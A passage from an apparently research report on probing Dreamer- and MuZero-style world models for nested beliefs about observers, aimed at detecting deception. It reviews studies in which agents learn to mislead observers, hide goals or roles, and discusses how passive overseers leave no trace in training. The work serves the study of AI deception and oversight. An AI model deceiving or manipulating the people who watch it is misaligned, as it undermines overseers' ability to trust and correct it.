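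DreamerV3 clips its losses, which can give the model even less reason to represent an observer's belief. Suppose the observer opens each box half the time, and the model records the choice in one of its discrete variables. Failing to predict the choice adds only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, to the dynamics loss, which gives no training signal below 1 nat. The prediction loss wouldn't teach the model to predict the choice either, because the decoder works from a latent state that already includes the new frame. In a scene with no other surprises, DreamerV3 could therefore go without predicting the observer's choice. A busier scene would usually keep the dynamics loss above the threshold, as would recording the choice in two variables. This is an inference from the published loss, not a reported failure, but it is a reason to avoid very bare test environments.

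### What MuZero can leave out

MuZero has no decoder, so visible behaviour matters to it only if it bears on reward, value or policy. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the theory of such models. It starts from the Bellman operator, which takes a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, and looks one step ahead:

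$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s, A) + \gamma\, v(S') \,\big]$$

The action $A$ comes from the policy, the next state $S'$ comes from the environment, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. A learned model has an operator of its own, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$, which uses the model's rewards and next states. Value equivalence is relative to two chosen sets, one of policies ($\Pi$) and one of functions ($\mathcal{V}$). A model has it if its operator gives the same results as the environment's across both sets:

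$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

Enlarging the set of policies or the set of functions leaves fewer models that meet the definition. If the sets include every policy and every function, only a perfect model of the environment qualifies, so a model can omit parts of the environment only if the sets are limited.

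A later version, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), limits the functions by requiring only that the model give each policy its true value, $\tilde v_\pi = v_\pi$. Many models can meet this condition even when $\Pi$ contains every policy, and planning in any of those models still yields a policy that is optimal in the real environment. The paper also proves a result directly relevant to observers. If each state splits into two parts, $x$ and $y$, and no policy's value ever depends on $y$, a model can have any dynamics for $y$ and remain properly value equivalent. Under mild assumptions, minimising MuZero's loss also minimises an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. A trained MuZero only approximates proper value equivalence, as He and colleagues found when they measured its value predictions.

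In the two-box example, let $y$ be the observer's confidence, either 0.6 or 0.9, and let $x$ be everything else. At either level of confidence, the agent earns 1 if the object is on the right and 0 if it is on the left. A value-equivalent model can therefore merge the two observers. It can't merge them with an observer whose confidence is 0.3, because that observer would open the right-hand box.

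Whether 0.6 and 0.9 remain interchangeable depends on what else can happen. Suppose the object, when it is on the right, makes a noise in half the rounds before the observer chooses, and the observer expects a noise from the right-hand box a third as often when the object is on the left. Hearing the noise lowers the observer's confidence that the object is on the left from 0.6 to 0.33, or from 0.9 to 0.75. The less confident observer then opens the right-hand box and finds the object, so the agent's expected reward is 0.5 against that observer and 1 against the more confident one. Both designs therefore have to keep the distinction. The designs would differ in a third case, where the less confident observer might glance at the right-hand box before opening the left one.

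| How an observer at 0.6 differs from one at 0.9 | Must Dreamer keep the distinction? | Must MuZero? |
|---|---|---|
| In confidence only | No | No |
| It glances at the other box, with no effect on reward | Yes | No |
| A noise can change which box it opens | Yes | Yes |

MuZero's latent state could also leave out much more than the observer's confidence. If the agent's only action for moving the object is "switch boxes", the best action and the reward are the same whether the object is on the left and the observer expects it there, or on the right and the observer expects it there. A latent state that recorded only whether the observer is right about the object would meet all three of MuZero's losses without containing the object's position or what the observer believes. Separate actions for "move left" and "move right" would rule this out, because the policy loss would then require different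 outputs in the two situations.

Some later relatives of MuZero, such as EfficientZero, also train the latent state to predict its successor. As Ni and colleagues point out, a latent state that never changed would predict its successor perfectly. The extra loss alone therefore gives the model no reason to store anything about the observer. It only requires that what the state stores be enough to predict the same things at the next step. The observers at 0.6 and 0.9 can still share a state if nothing later distinguishes them.

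### What networks trained on value actually retain

A network can keep information that its losses don't require. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, measured how much recurrent networks keep. They trained the networks to predict the value of each action, with no world model, and estimated the mutual information between the hidden states and the correct belief state, which is the number of bits that one gives about the other. In one task, the agent sees at the start of a corridor which way the treasure lies and has to remember this until it reaches the junction at the far end. For a corridor of length 50, the mutual information rose during training to about 6.5 bits, close to the maximum of 6.67.

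Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables that drifted at random and had no bearing on reward. The hidden state's information about the beliefs over these variables fell during training and kept falling long after the agent had found the best policy, but it did not vanish. With four such variables, the hidden state still carried more information about them than about the task, because there was much more to know about them. Although these were the agent's own beliefs about a maze, not beliefs about another mind, the result suggests that a probe of a MuZero-style agent might find traces of an observer's confidence even if the agent had no use for it, especially early in training.

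*Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training on outcomes alone can be enough to recover everything relevant. The proof covers linear systems with Gaussian noise, in which a controller tries to keep a quadratic cost low. One of the paper's methods resembles MuZero in learning the dynamics only by predicting costs. It recovers the best estimate of the hidden state, up to a change of coordinates, provided that every component of the state eventually affects the costs. An observer's belief is unlikely to obey linear dynamics, so the theorem doesn't transfer directly. The same condition applies as in the boxes, though, since training gives MuZero reason to represent a belief to the extent that the belief affects the agent's future reward.

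### Observers who act and observers who only watch

Training gives both designs reason to track what an observer will do if the observer opens boxes, because the observer's belief then affects outcomes that the losses measure. The same is true of a human who rates the agent's episodes, if the rating depends on what the human noticed and the agent receives it as reward.

Many of the observers that matter for safety have no effect on the agent's observations or rewards during training. A person might watch the agent on a screen throughout training without ever intervening, or read its logs afterwards and decide whether to deploy it. Two histories that differ only in what this person believes lead to the same observations and rewards, so even a perfect Dreamer state can represent them identically. The agent might apply what it learned from observers who did react to this person, but no loss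 would correct a wrong estimate. A probe for the beliefs of an observer who had no influence on training will therefore probably find nothing, and that result is weak evidence about how the agent treats observers whose reactions affected its reward.

Even when the observer does act, the latent state may have no separate variable for its belief. In the basic two-box example, the observer's choice depends only on where it last saw the object. An agent could store that location, and the later layers of the network could map "last seen on the left" directly to "opens the left box". After one round behind the shutter, the observer's credence is always 0.9 for the box where it last saw the object, so a probe could learn to output 0.9 from the stored location even if the network never computed that credence.

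A dedicated variable for an observer's belief becomes more useful as the number of ways to acquire that belief grows. Suppose an observer can learn an object's location in five ways, such as seeing it, hearing it or reading a label, and the belief affects four kinds of behaviour. Linking each source directly to each behaviour takes 5 × 4 = 20 connections, while routing them all through one belief variable takes 5 + 4 = 9. A large network can easily fit 20 connections, so it may not need the saving. Still, the comparison suggests that experiments should use environments where observers learn things in many ways and act on them in many ways, since a nested belief is most likely to form there.

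### Why a theorem about general agents does not settle it

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, even if its designers didn't give it one. The environment may contain observers with beliefs, but it doesn't necessarily follow that a sufficiently capable agent must model those beliefs.

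The theorem concerns an agent that receives a goal along with its history and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. On every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible. Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Anyone who can query the agent can then compute an estimate $\hat P$ with

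$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof gives the agent a series of choices between two goals. One is that the given next state follows on at most $k$ of a fixed number of tries, and the other is that it follows on more than $k$. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. A competent agent picks the more likely goal, so the value of $k$ at which its choice changes gives an estimate of the probability. If the agent handles goals 101 steps deep, with $\delta$ at 0.1 and a true probability of 0.9, the estimate is off by at most 0.045. Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and recovered an accurate model even though the agent failed completely at some goals. They also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step need not have learned these probabilities.

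The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment. If that state included the observer's belief, the agent would receive the belief as an input and would not have to estimate it from the history, which is the hard part. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes the assumption, but the goals still refer to hidden states. Cifuentes notes that if they referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. In the boxes example, the agent would need to be good at goals such as "get the observer to believe 'left' in seven of the next ten rounds", with success judged by someone who could see the belief. Standard Dreamer and MuZero agents train on a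 single reward and are not tested on anything like this.

Even an agent that did master such goals might have no nested belief. The theorem recovers transition probabilities, which would describe how observers' beliefs tend to change, not what a particular observer believes now. In the proof by Cifuentes, for example, the optimal policy acts at random after its first choice and ignores its observations entirely. The agent needs the right probabilities to make that first choice, but it never has to track the hidden state, and it can achieve its goal without knowing that it has. The theorem also extracts its model from the agent's choices across many goals and does not locate it in the network, where a probe would have to look.

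### World models with a place for other agents

The designer of a world model can reserve part of the latent state for representing other agents. *Dreaming of Others* (Leroy-Stone, 2026) proposes this for Dreamer but reports no results. The proposal splits the stochastic vector into two parts, $z_t = [z_t^{\text{env}}, z_t^{\text{team}}]$. One decoder reconstructs the observation from the environment part, and another predicts a teammate's next action from the teammate part. The actor and critic receive the teammate part as well, so the agent can practise in imagination with different kinds of partner.

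The proposal calls its second decoder a theory-of-mind head, after the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others, but the label it trains on is an action. Observers who assign probability 0.6 and 0.9 to the object being on the left both open the left box, so training doesn't require the head to distinguish them. It also doesn't require the head to distinguish an observer who thinks the object is on the left from one who prefers left-hand boxes. The split would still help an investigator by narrowing the search to a smaller vector, provided that training kept information about the teammate there.

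*MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) tests a more ambitious design, which extends TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned latent model and, like MuZero, has no decoder for observations. Each agent first learns to explain its own behaviour, using one network to infer its goal from its actions and another to infer its "belief" from an action and the inferred goal. The correct answers are available during training because the goal and the belief are the agent's own. A further loss penalises inferred pairs that would not reproduce the original actions. The agent then applies the same two networks to other agents' actions and uses the results to predict what those agents will do.

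Wang and colleagues tested MetaMind, a multi-agent world model, in *StarCraft* battles that require teamwork. On one hard map, they report that it won 80.4% of its battles, compared with 72.4% and 46.1% for two other multi-agent world models. When they replaced one member of a trained team with an unfamiliar agent, MetaMind's median win rate, averaged over eight maps, was 62.7%, compared with 25.9% for the better of the other two. The paper's theorems give conditions for identifying another agent's goal correctly. Its main experiments measure win rates and the time needed to identify goals, neither of which shows whether an inferred belief matches what the other agent believes.

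The design has an obvious gap for false beliefs because it doesn't account for what the other agent could see. "Belief" here means the vector an agent computes from its own observation and goal, but the network that infers another agent's belief receives only that agent's action and inferred goal. In the two-box example, an observer who stands still while the shutter is closed and one who stands still while it is open would get the same inferred belief, though only the second has seen the object move. The observer's choice of box would distinguish them, but by then the agent has already had to decide whether to move the object. Moreno and colleagues took a more direct approach by training agents with explicit models of one another's beliefs in a game called Running with Scissors.

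## Choosing the form in which a nested belief is decoded

Before training a probe, an investigator must decide what it should output. Suppose again that the agent in the two-box example thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the observer peeked. The agent then assigns probability 0.8 to the observer having 0.9 credence in "left" and probability 0.2 to the observer having zero credence in it. A probe could output a single probability for "left", the observer's whole distribution over possibilities, a set of samples from that distribution, or the box the observer will open. If the observer is a neural network, the probe could also try to reproduce that network's internal vector. Each of these outputs can lose information, and whether the loss matters depends on the definition of deception.

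### One probability for one proposition

The simplest target is the observer's probability for a single proposition, such as "the object is on the left". *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used a yes-or-no version on the language models Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Its probes classified a statement as true or false from the point of view of a story's protagonist, or of an "oracle" who knows the facts. A joint probe predicted which of the four combinations of these labels applied. In two of them the protagonist and the oracle disagree, as they do when the protagonist has a false belief.

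A yes-or-no answer can't separate an observer at 0.6 from one at 0.9. A probability can, but it still mixes the agent's uncertainty about the observer with the observer's uncertainty about the boxes. If a probe minimises squared error over rounds that look alike to the agent, it will settle on the $q$ that minimises

$$0.8\,(q - 0.9)^2 + 0.2\,(q - 0)^2,$$

which is 0.72, a probability that the observer never holds. Cross-entropy, the other common loss, has its minimum at the same place.

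*Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) uses these two losses to score agents' predictions of one another's beliefs. In its game, an adversary watches a team to work out which of two landmarks is the target, while the team tries to hide the answer. When the team received a bonus for predicting others' beliefs accurately, its average reward rose from 2.21 to 2.76 and the adversary's fell from −15.17 to −17.78. These preliminary results suggest that predicting even a simple belief target can help agents mislead another agent. However, the bonus also rewards agents for steering others into predictable beliefs, so better prediction may not explain the whole gain.

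### The whole distribution

When there are more than two possibilities, the probability of one may not show whether another is more likely. In deceptive path planning, an agent travels to one of several possible goals while an observer tries to guess which. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) describes a criterion under which an action is deceptive if the real goal does not dominate the others in probability. Suppose the observer gives the real goal a probability of 0.4. If the two other goals have 0.3 each, the real goal is the most likely, but if they have 0.55 and 0.05, a decoy is more likely. A probe for the real goal alone would output 0.4 in both cases. *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks* (2024) also distinguishes exaggeration, where the agent heads for a decoy, from ambiguity, where the observer ends up giving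 every goal the same probability. To tell these two apart, a probe has to decode the probability of every goal.

In *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) use such a list to train agents in games with hidden roles, like Avalon. For each observer, an agent can keep a list of probabilities for the roles the observer might think it has, and it updates the list by Bayes' rule after each of its own actions. A learned critic estimates how much reward each set of lists will lead to. The agent can therefore learn either to hide or reveal its role, whereas an earlier method, Bayesian belief manipulation, always rewards hiding it.

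A row of probabilities gives a single estimate of the observer's belief, without recording how sure the agent is about it. That estimate is enough to predict the observer's action if the observer responds to each possibility in proportion to its probability, as Sane and colleagues assume. Such an observer would open the left box with probability 0.9 if it hadn't peeked and 0 if it had. The agent gives probability 0.8 to its not having peeked, so the overall probability is 0.72, the same as the average belief. The scripted observer instead opens whichever box it thinks more likely, so the agent should expect it to open the left one with probability 0.8, which can't be worked out from the average belief alone.

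Networks can store whole distributions in a form that is easy to decode. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict sequences produced by two simple simulated agents that react to each other. A linear probe recovered the correct probabilities for each agent's hidden state with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. When they replaced the part of the activations encoding one agent's state with its counterpart from another sequence, the predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied. The decoded beliefs are the transformer's own, so the experiment does not test whether networks form nested beliefs.

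The transformers in the same experiment kept their beliefs about each agent in separate parts of the activations, which saves space. If one agent has three possible states and another has four, separate distributions take 2 + 3 = 5 numbers, while a joint distribution takes 3 × 4 − 1 = 11. An investigator could also train a separate probe for each observer, but these probes would miss any correlation between the observers. For example, if two people stand together at the shutter, the agent may expect that either both peeked or neither did.

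### Predicted actions

Actions are the easiest labels to collect, because anyone can record which box the observer opens. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet on the actions of agents in a grid maze. An agent would see its favourite object, then walk away to reach a subgoal. Sometimes the objects then changed places out of its sight. ToMnet's input showed the whole maze, but the network correctly predicted that the agent would tend to act as if the object were still in its old location. It learned to do this even when its training data contained no swaps.

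ToMnet could not output what an agent believed, and Rabinowitz and colleagues found it difficult to extract beliefs that had no immediate effect on behaviour. They therefore trained the agents to output a probability for every possible location of each object, and trained ToMnet to predict those outputs from behaviour. This made the beliefs explicit but required access to the agents' internal states. The agents' policies did not depend on the belief outputs, which were an extra readout from the same memory.

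For the boxes, a probe for actions would output "left" with probability 0.8. That is what the agent needs to plan, but like the action labels in *Dreaming of Others*, it can't separate belief from preference or show how confident the observer is.

### Neural codes

If the observer is a neural network, one possible target is its memory vector, or neural code. Moreno and colleagues rejected this target for training agents to model one another, although it might seem the most faithful one. One agent's model would have assigned a likelihood to the other agent's code, but the distance between two codes is a poor guide to the distance between the beliefs they encode.

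The distance between two of a network's code vectors can be a poor measure of how much the beliefs they encode differ. Suppose each code has two numbers, and the network uses the first as its probability of "left" and ignores the second. The codes (0.9, 0) and (0.9, 5) then encode the same belief but lie 5 apart, while (0.9, 0) and (0.1, 0) encode nearly opposite beliefs and lie only 0.8 apart. A model trained to minimize its distance from the right code would mostly learn to predict the second number, which doesn't affect the belief. This method also can't be used when the observer is a person, because a person has no such vector to record.

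Learned embeddings of other agents have a related drawback, since they don't give a probability for anything until someone trains another decoder on them. One example is the "latent beliefs" in *Latent Theory of Mind in World Models for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Leroy-Stone, 2026), which are embeddings of a teammate's behaviour in a proposed version of Dreamer.

### Learning from nested samples

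Moreno and colleagues represented a belief by samples from it. A belief that assigns probability 0.9 to "left" becomes $K$ guesses about the object's location, about nine in ten of which are "left". Models can compare these collections of guesses directly because each guess is an ordinary state of the world.

Training starts with the agent's own belief. A recurrent network turns agent $i$'s history into a code $\hat b^0(i)$, and a decoder turns the code into a distribution over states. Both learn to give a high probability to the true state, which the training procedure makes available after the fact:

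$$\mathcal{L}^0 = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log p\big(S \mid \hat b^0(i)\big)$$

To learn a nested belief, the agent has to answer two questions. One is what it would have known if it had seen what the other player saw. Training answers this by giving the agent the other player's recorded history. The agent runs its own network over that history and draws $K$ states $s^{(1)}, \dots, s^{(K)}$ from the resulting belief. The other question is what the agent should think the other player knows, given only what the agent itself has seen. For this, a second model sees only the agent's own code and learns to give a high probability to the whole collection of samples:

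$$\mathcal{L}^1 = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log p\big(s^{(1)}, \dots, s^{(K)} \mid \hat b^1(i)\big)$$

The model generates a collection in two steps. It draws a hidden variable $Z$, which stands for one thing the other player might believe, and then draws all $K$ states given that value of $Z$:

$$p\big(s^{(1)}, \dots, s^{(K)} \mid \hat b^1\big) = \int p(Z \mid \hat b^1) \prod_{k=1}^{K} p\big(s^{(k)} \mid Z, \hat b^1\big)\, dZ$$

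For the boxes, one value of $Z$ could mean that the observer peeked and another that it didn't. About a fifth of collections would then contain only "right" samples, and the rest would contain mostly "left" samples. This preserves the observer's uncertainty about the object as variation within a collection, and the agent's uncertainty about the observer as variation across collections.

The integral is too hard to compute exactly, so Moreno and colleagues use a variational autoencoder. An extra network infers a likely $Z$ from the collection, and training improves a lower bound on the likelihood. Models of this kind often learn to ignore $Z$, which would erase the distinction between an observer who peeked and one who didn't. Limiting the reconstruction error during training made the models use $Z$ more consistently.

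For beliefs about beliefs about beliefs, the samples become collections of collections. With $n$ players, $K$ samples and $l$ levels of nesting, the computation grows as $O((nK)^l)$, so with three players and ten samples, each extra level multiplies it by about 30. Moreno and colleagues expect much smaller benefits from each further level, and the two-box example needs only one.

The method needs the other player's history but not its network, so in principle it could work for a human observer if researchers recorded what that person saw. However, the samples come from the agent's own network, so they represent what the agent would have believed in the observer's place, which may differ from what the observer believes.

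### The Tiger game

The two-player tiger game described earlier shows why one sample isn't enough. Only the first player can tell which door a growl comes from. Let $p$ be the first player's probability that the tiger is on the left. Before any growl, $p$ is 0.5. After the first growl, $p$ is equally likely to be 1 or 0, as far as the second player knows.

If the second player learns from one sample of the first player's belief, the sample is "left" with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 after a growl, and also 0.5 after silence. More training cannot help, because the two situations produce identical data. With $K$ samples from the same belief, the chance that all of them are "left" is

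$$0.5 \times 1^K + 0.5 \times 0^K = 0.5 \ \text{ after a growl}, \qquad 0.5^K \ \text{ after silence.}$$

| Samples | All "left" after a growl | All "left" after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.001 |

Moreno and colleagues tested this by training agents to play the second player, who earns 1 for correctly guessing whether the first player will open a door or go on listening. The first player followed the optimal policy. The second player's policy received samples from its own belief model as input, so a model that couldn't tell a growl from silence left the policy with nothing to go on. Agents trained with $K = 10$ solved the game and those trained with $K = 1$ failed badly. (One passage gives the failing value as $K = 11$, which is a misprint for 1.)

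A version with a third player adds a level of nesting. The second player stands either near enough to hear growls or too far away, and it can decline to guess. The third player never hears the tiger but can see where the second player is standing, and has to predict whether the second player will guess. Again, only agents trained with ten samples succeeded.

A probe for actions would have worked easily in the two-player game, since the second player only has to predict an action. The game therefore shows only that a nested belief trained on single samples can lose information the agent needs, not that samples are the best target for every purpose.

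### How many samples are enough

This problem also arises outside the tiger example. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) looked for a loss function, computed from single outcomes, that would reward a learner for honestly reporting a distribution over distributions. They proved a general negative result and concluded that no meaningful loss of this kind seems to exist.

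*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example with the same structure as the Tiger game. A model gives a group of X-rays a 50% chance of needing a cast. That could mean either that every scan is ambiguous, or that half clearly need a cast and half clearly don't. One label per scan can't distinguish these cases, but a second doctor's independent opinion can, because the doctors will always agree about clear scans and disagree about half of the ambiguous ones.

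Pairs are enough for the Tiger game and the X-rays, but they can fail for the boxes. Compare the agent's nested belief there with one that puts 0.64 on an observer at 0.99 and 0.36 on an observer at 0.24:

| Nested belief | One sample is "left" | Two of two | Three of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on 0.9, 0.2 on 0 | 0.72 | 0.648 | 0.583 |
| 0.64 on 0.99, 0.36 on 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.648 | 0.626 |

It takes three samples to distinguish the two. The difference matters to the agent, which should expect the observer to open the left box with probability 0.8 in one case and 0.64 in the other. Vandermeulen and Scott (2015) proved the general rule in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*. If the observer might hold any of $m$ beliefs, $2m - 1$ samples per collection are always enough to identify the mixture, and for every $m$ there are mixtures that $2m - 2$ samples cannot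 identify.

If the number of possible beliefs has no limit, no fixed number of samples recovers the nested belief exactly. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) shows that $K$ yes-or-no samples contain no information beyond the first $K$ moments of the distribution (the averages of $p$, $p^2$ and so on up to $p^K$). In the worst case, the expected error of any method is more than $1/(4K)$, or 0.025 with ten samples. The error here is the average distance, on the scale from 0 to 1, that probability would have to move to correct the estimate. Increasing $K$ also requires more data. For one procedure that Ahdritz and colleagues propose, the number of examples grows as $|\mathcal{Y}|^K$, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible labels.

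With a scripted observer, an experimenter should be able to avoid sampling by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into bins and training the probe to predict which bin contains the script's probability for "left". Among rounds that look the same to the agent, the label would be the bin containing 0.9 in 80% and the bin containing 0 in 20%, and the probe would learn those proportions. Bengs and colleagues' result doesn't rule this out, because the loss compares the probe's prediction with the observer's belief itself, not with a single draw from it.

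Bins become impractical when the observer has many possibilities to consider. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 ways to divide probability between two boxes, 66 among three goals and 92,378 among ten. Samples are more useful in such cases. But if the observer is a person who opens one box per round, the investigator gets only one choice for each belief and would do better to ask for a probability.

### Running with Scissors

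Moreno and colleagues' larger experiment used a grid-world version of rock-paper-scissors. Two players move around a 15-by-23 grid collecting the three kinds of item, and each sees only a small window near its position. An episode ends after 1,000 steps, or earlier if one player tags the other. The payoff then depends on how the two inventories match up, so a player does best by working out what its opponent is collecting, then gathering whatever beats it. The inventories, which are private, are the "state" that the agents' belief models describe.

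The agents trained in a mixed population. Three specialists received a bonus of 5 whenever they picked up their favourite item, three others pursued the ordinary reward, and the seventh was the type of agent under test. Moreno and colleagues compared four types:

| Agent under test | What its second recurrent network learned from |
|---|---|
| Own beliefs | Predicting the inventories |
| Own and nested beliefs | Predicting the inventories and the opponent's beliefs about them |
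| Model-free baseline | Reward alone |
| Trajectory predictor | Predicting the opponent's actions and visual observations |

Both agent types with belief models clearly earned more than the model-free baseline over six runs, while the trajectory predictor did poorly. This is weak evidence against using actions as the target, because the trajectory predictor also had to model its opponent's view, much of which would have had little to do with strategy. The belief models had a hand-crafted target that contained the private information most relevant to winning. Their advantage may come mainly from that target having less irrelevant information.

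Moreno and colleagues then trained three agents with nested beliefs alongside three that had beliefs only about the state. Over eight runs, the agents with nested beliefs earned more on average. When the researchers repeated the experiment with $K = 1$, the advantage disappeared, and the agents with nested beliefs seemed to do slightly worse, with more variable results.

The second experiment suggests that extra experience alone doesn't explain the advantage of learning nested beliefs in the first. An agent learning nested beliefs also trains on its opponent's recorded histories, which an agent learning only its own beliefs doesn't need, but the agents with $K = 1$ trained on those histories too and did no better for it. The number of samples therefore mattered, though ten samples also give a less noisy training signal than one. The Tiger game is better evidence that the structure of the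 belief matters, because a single sample fails there however much data the agent has.

Moreno and colleagues show that a network can learn a nested belief in the form of samples, and that an agent can use it to win. They do not show that an ordinary world model would develop nested beliefs. They trained the network to form these beliefs, using the true state and the other player's history after the fact, and their loss directly changed the network that fed the policy. Neither Dreamer nor MuZero has such a loss or receives an observer's history.

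The model-free baseline comes closer to what an investigator would face. It also had belief models, but they worked much like probes because their losses did not change its recurrent networks. Agent types whose belief models predicted the inventories better tended to earn more. This suggests that training on reward alone left less information about the inventories in the baseline's memory, although the comparison concerns agents' own beliefs, and the baseline had no world model.

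### Matching the form to the definition

The definitions of deception discussed earlier call for different readings:

| Definition | What to decode |
|---|---|
| Intentionally causing a false belief (traditional) | How likely the agent thinks each possible level of confidence in the false proposition is |
| Intentionally causing a decision based on a false belief (Sahbane and colleagues) | The observer's predicted action |
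| Hiding a real goal or role | The observer's distribution over all the goals or roles |
| Moving a listener away from the truth (Abdulhai and colleagues) | The average probability the listener gives each fact |
| Benefiting when a receiver acts on a belief the signaller doesn't share (Chen and colleagues) | The agent's own belief |

For the traditional definition, an average can be misleading. Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that the observer peeked. The agent then expects an even chance of leaving the observer 90% confident of something false, and it may have moved the object for that reason. But the average probability for "left" is 0.45, which suggests that the agent doesn't expect the observer to be fooled. A probe that outputs a probability for each level of the observer's confidence would show the even chance of a confident false belief.

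An investigator can apply Sahbane and colleagues' behavioural test for belief to the agent's model by decoding the observer's action, as the agent predicts it, in three rounds: the actual round, a matching round where the observer has seen the object on the left, and a matching round where it has seen the object on the right. If the first prediction matches the second and differs from the third, the agent expects the observer to believe "left" in the behavioural sense. This test does not require the investigator to decode a probability.

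Abdulhai and colleagues score a conversation by the listener's actual beliefs, but an investigator might want to know what score the speaker expects. Average probabilities are enough to calculate this because each fact is either true or false. The listener's distance from the truth is therefore either its probability for the fact or one minus that probability, so the average distance depends only on the average probability.

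Averages also fail when testing whether the agent wants to keep an observer uncertain. After a growl in the Tiger game, the 50–50 average makes the first player seem completely unsure, although that player is certain. The same mistake can occur with goals or roles, or when an investigator averages over several imagined futures. To avoid it, the probe has to output either a distribution over the observer's possible beliefs or sets of several samples, with each set drawn from a single belief.

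## Simulating the observer with the agent's own world model

An investigator can also estimate what an observer believes without training a probe on observers' beliefs. The agent's world model already turns observations into beliefs, so the investigator can work out what the observer saw, feed those observations through the model, and read off the resulting belief. In the two-box example, the observer saw the object go into the left-hand box and then saw a closed shutter. Given only those views, the world model should place the object in the left-hand box, even though the agent itself knows it is no longer there.

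The output is a latent state, so the investigator still has to decode it, but the classifier now has to predict the object's location rather than somebody's belief about it. The investigator can train this classifier on the object's true location, which any simulated environment can record.

### From the robot's view to the observer's belief

Chen, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Emission-Augmented Perspective-Taking (LEAPT) for Human-Robot Interaction*, built a detailed version for a robot working beside a person. The robot has its own camera and knows the person's pose, meaning where the person is and which way they face. During training only, it also receives a fuller image containing everything that matters for the task, such as the contents of a closed box. LEAPT then takes three steps:

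1. It samples a possible world. The model infers a latent state from the robot's own observations and decodes it into a full image of the scene. If the robot can't see into a box, some samples should show a tool inside and others should show the box empty.
2. It generates the person's view. A second network takes the full image and a pose, and outputs what a camera at that pose would see. The network learns this from the robot's own poses and camera images, and LEAPT then substitutes the person's pose.
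3. It infers the person's latent state. The robot's own inference network processes the generated views in order, as if the robot had seen them.

The intermediate full image turned out to be necessary. When Chen and colleagues tried to predict views directly from the robot's latent state, the network ignored the pose. In training, the latent state came from the same robot camera image that the network had to output, so the network didn't need the pose. As a result, substituting the person's pose afterwards failed to produce the person's view.

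Repeating the steps gives a set of possible worlds, each with its own samples of the person's belief. Suppose the person has looked into the boxes and the robot hasn't. The person is sure the tool is on the left in some sampled worlds and sure it is on the right in others. The robot can therefore represent that the person knows where the tool is, even though the robot doesn't. Moreno and colleagues' nested samples preserve the same distinction, but their training needs the other player's recorded history. LEAPT uses generated views instead.

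### Why one latent variable gave blurred averages

Chen and colleagues first tried a standard model with one latent variable per time step. During training, they gave its inference network the full image but randomly omitted it so that the network would learn to work without it. When the image was missing, the model became overconfident, and its samples clustered around a single latent state that decoded to a blurry average of the training images.

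Their likely explanation is that the model was averaging the possible images. Suppose a tool is equally often in the left and right boxes, and each box corresponds to one pixel that should be 1 if the tool is there and 0 if not. If the model picks one box, it is wrong half the time. Both pixels are then off by 1, for a squared error of 2, so the average error is 1. If it sets both pixels to 0.5, the error is always 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The blurred image therefore has the lower average error, even though it shows a scene that never occurs.

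LEAPT splits the latent state into a part the robot can observe, $z^{\text{vis}}$, and a part it can't, $z^{\text{hid}}$. In training, one network $q$ computes the hidden part from the full images $y$, while another network $p$ has to predict it from the visible part and the previous latent state and action. The loss includes the divergence between them:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\, q(z^{\text{hid}}_t \mid y_{1:t}) \;\|\; p(z^{\text{hid}}_t \mid z^{\text{vis}}_{t},\, z_{t-1},\, a_{t-1}) \,\big]$$

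Suppose the hidden part has one code for "tool on the left" and another for "tool on the right", and $q$ always picks the correct one. The inputs to $p$ are the same in both cases. If $p$ gives each code probability 0.5, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the average over the two cases rises to about 1.20, and if it gives one code probability 1, the average is infinite. The best prediction therefore reflects the real uncertainty. The decoder always trains with the correct code, so it can learn to draw sharp images. After training, LEAPT samples the hidden part from $p$, so each sample can show a definite scene and the uncertainty appears as differences between samples.

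### The three tasks and the virtual-reality study

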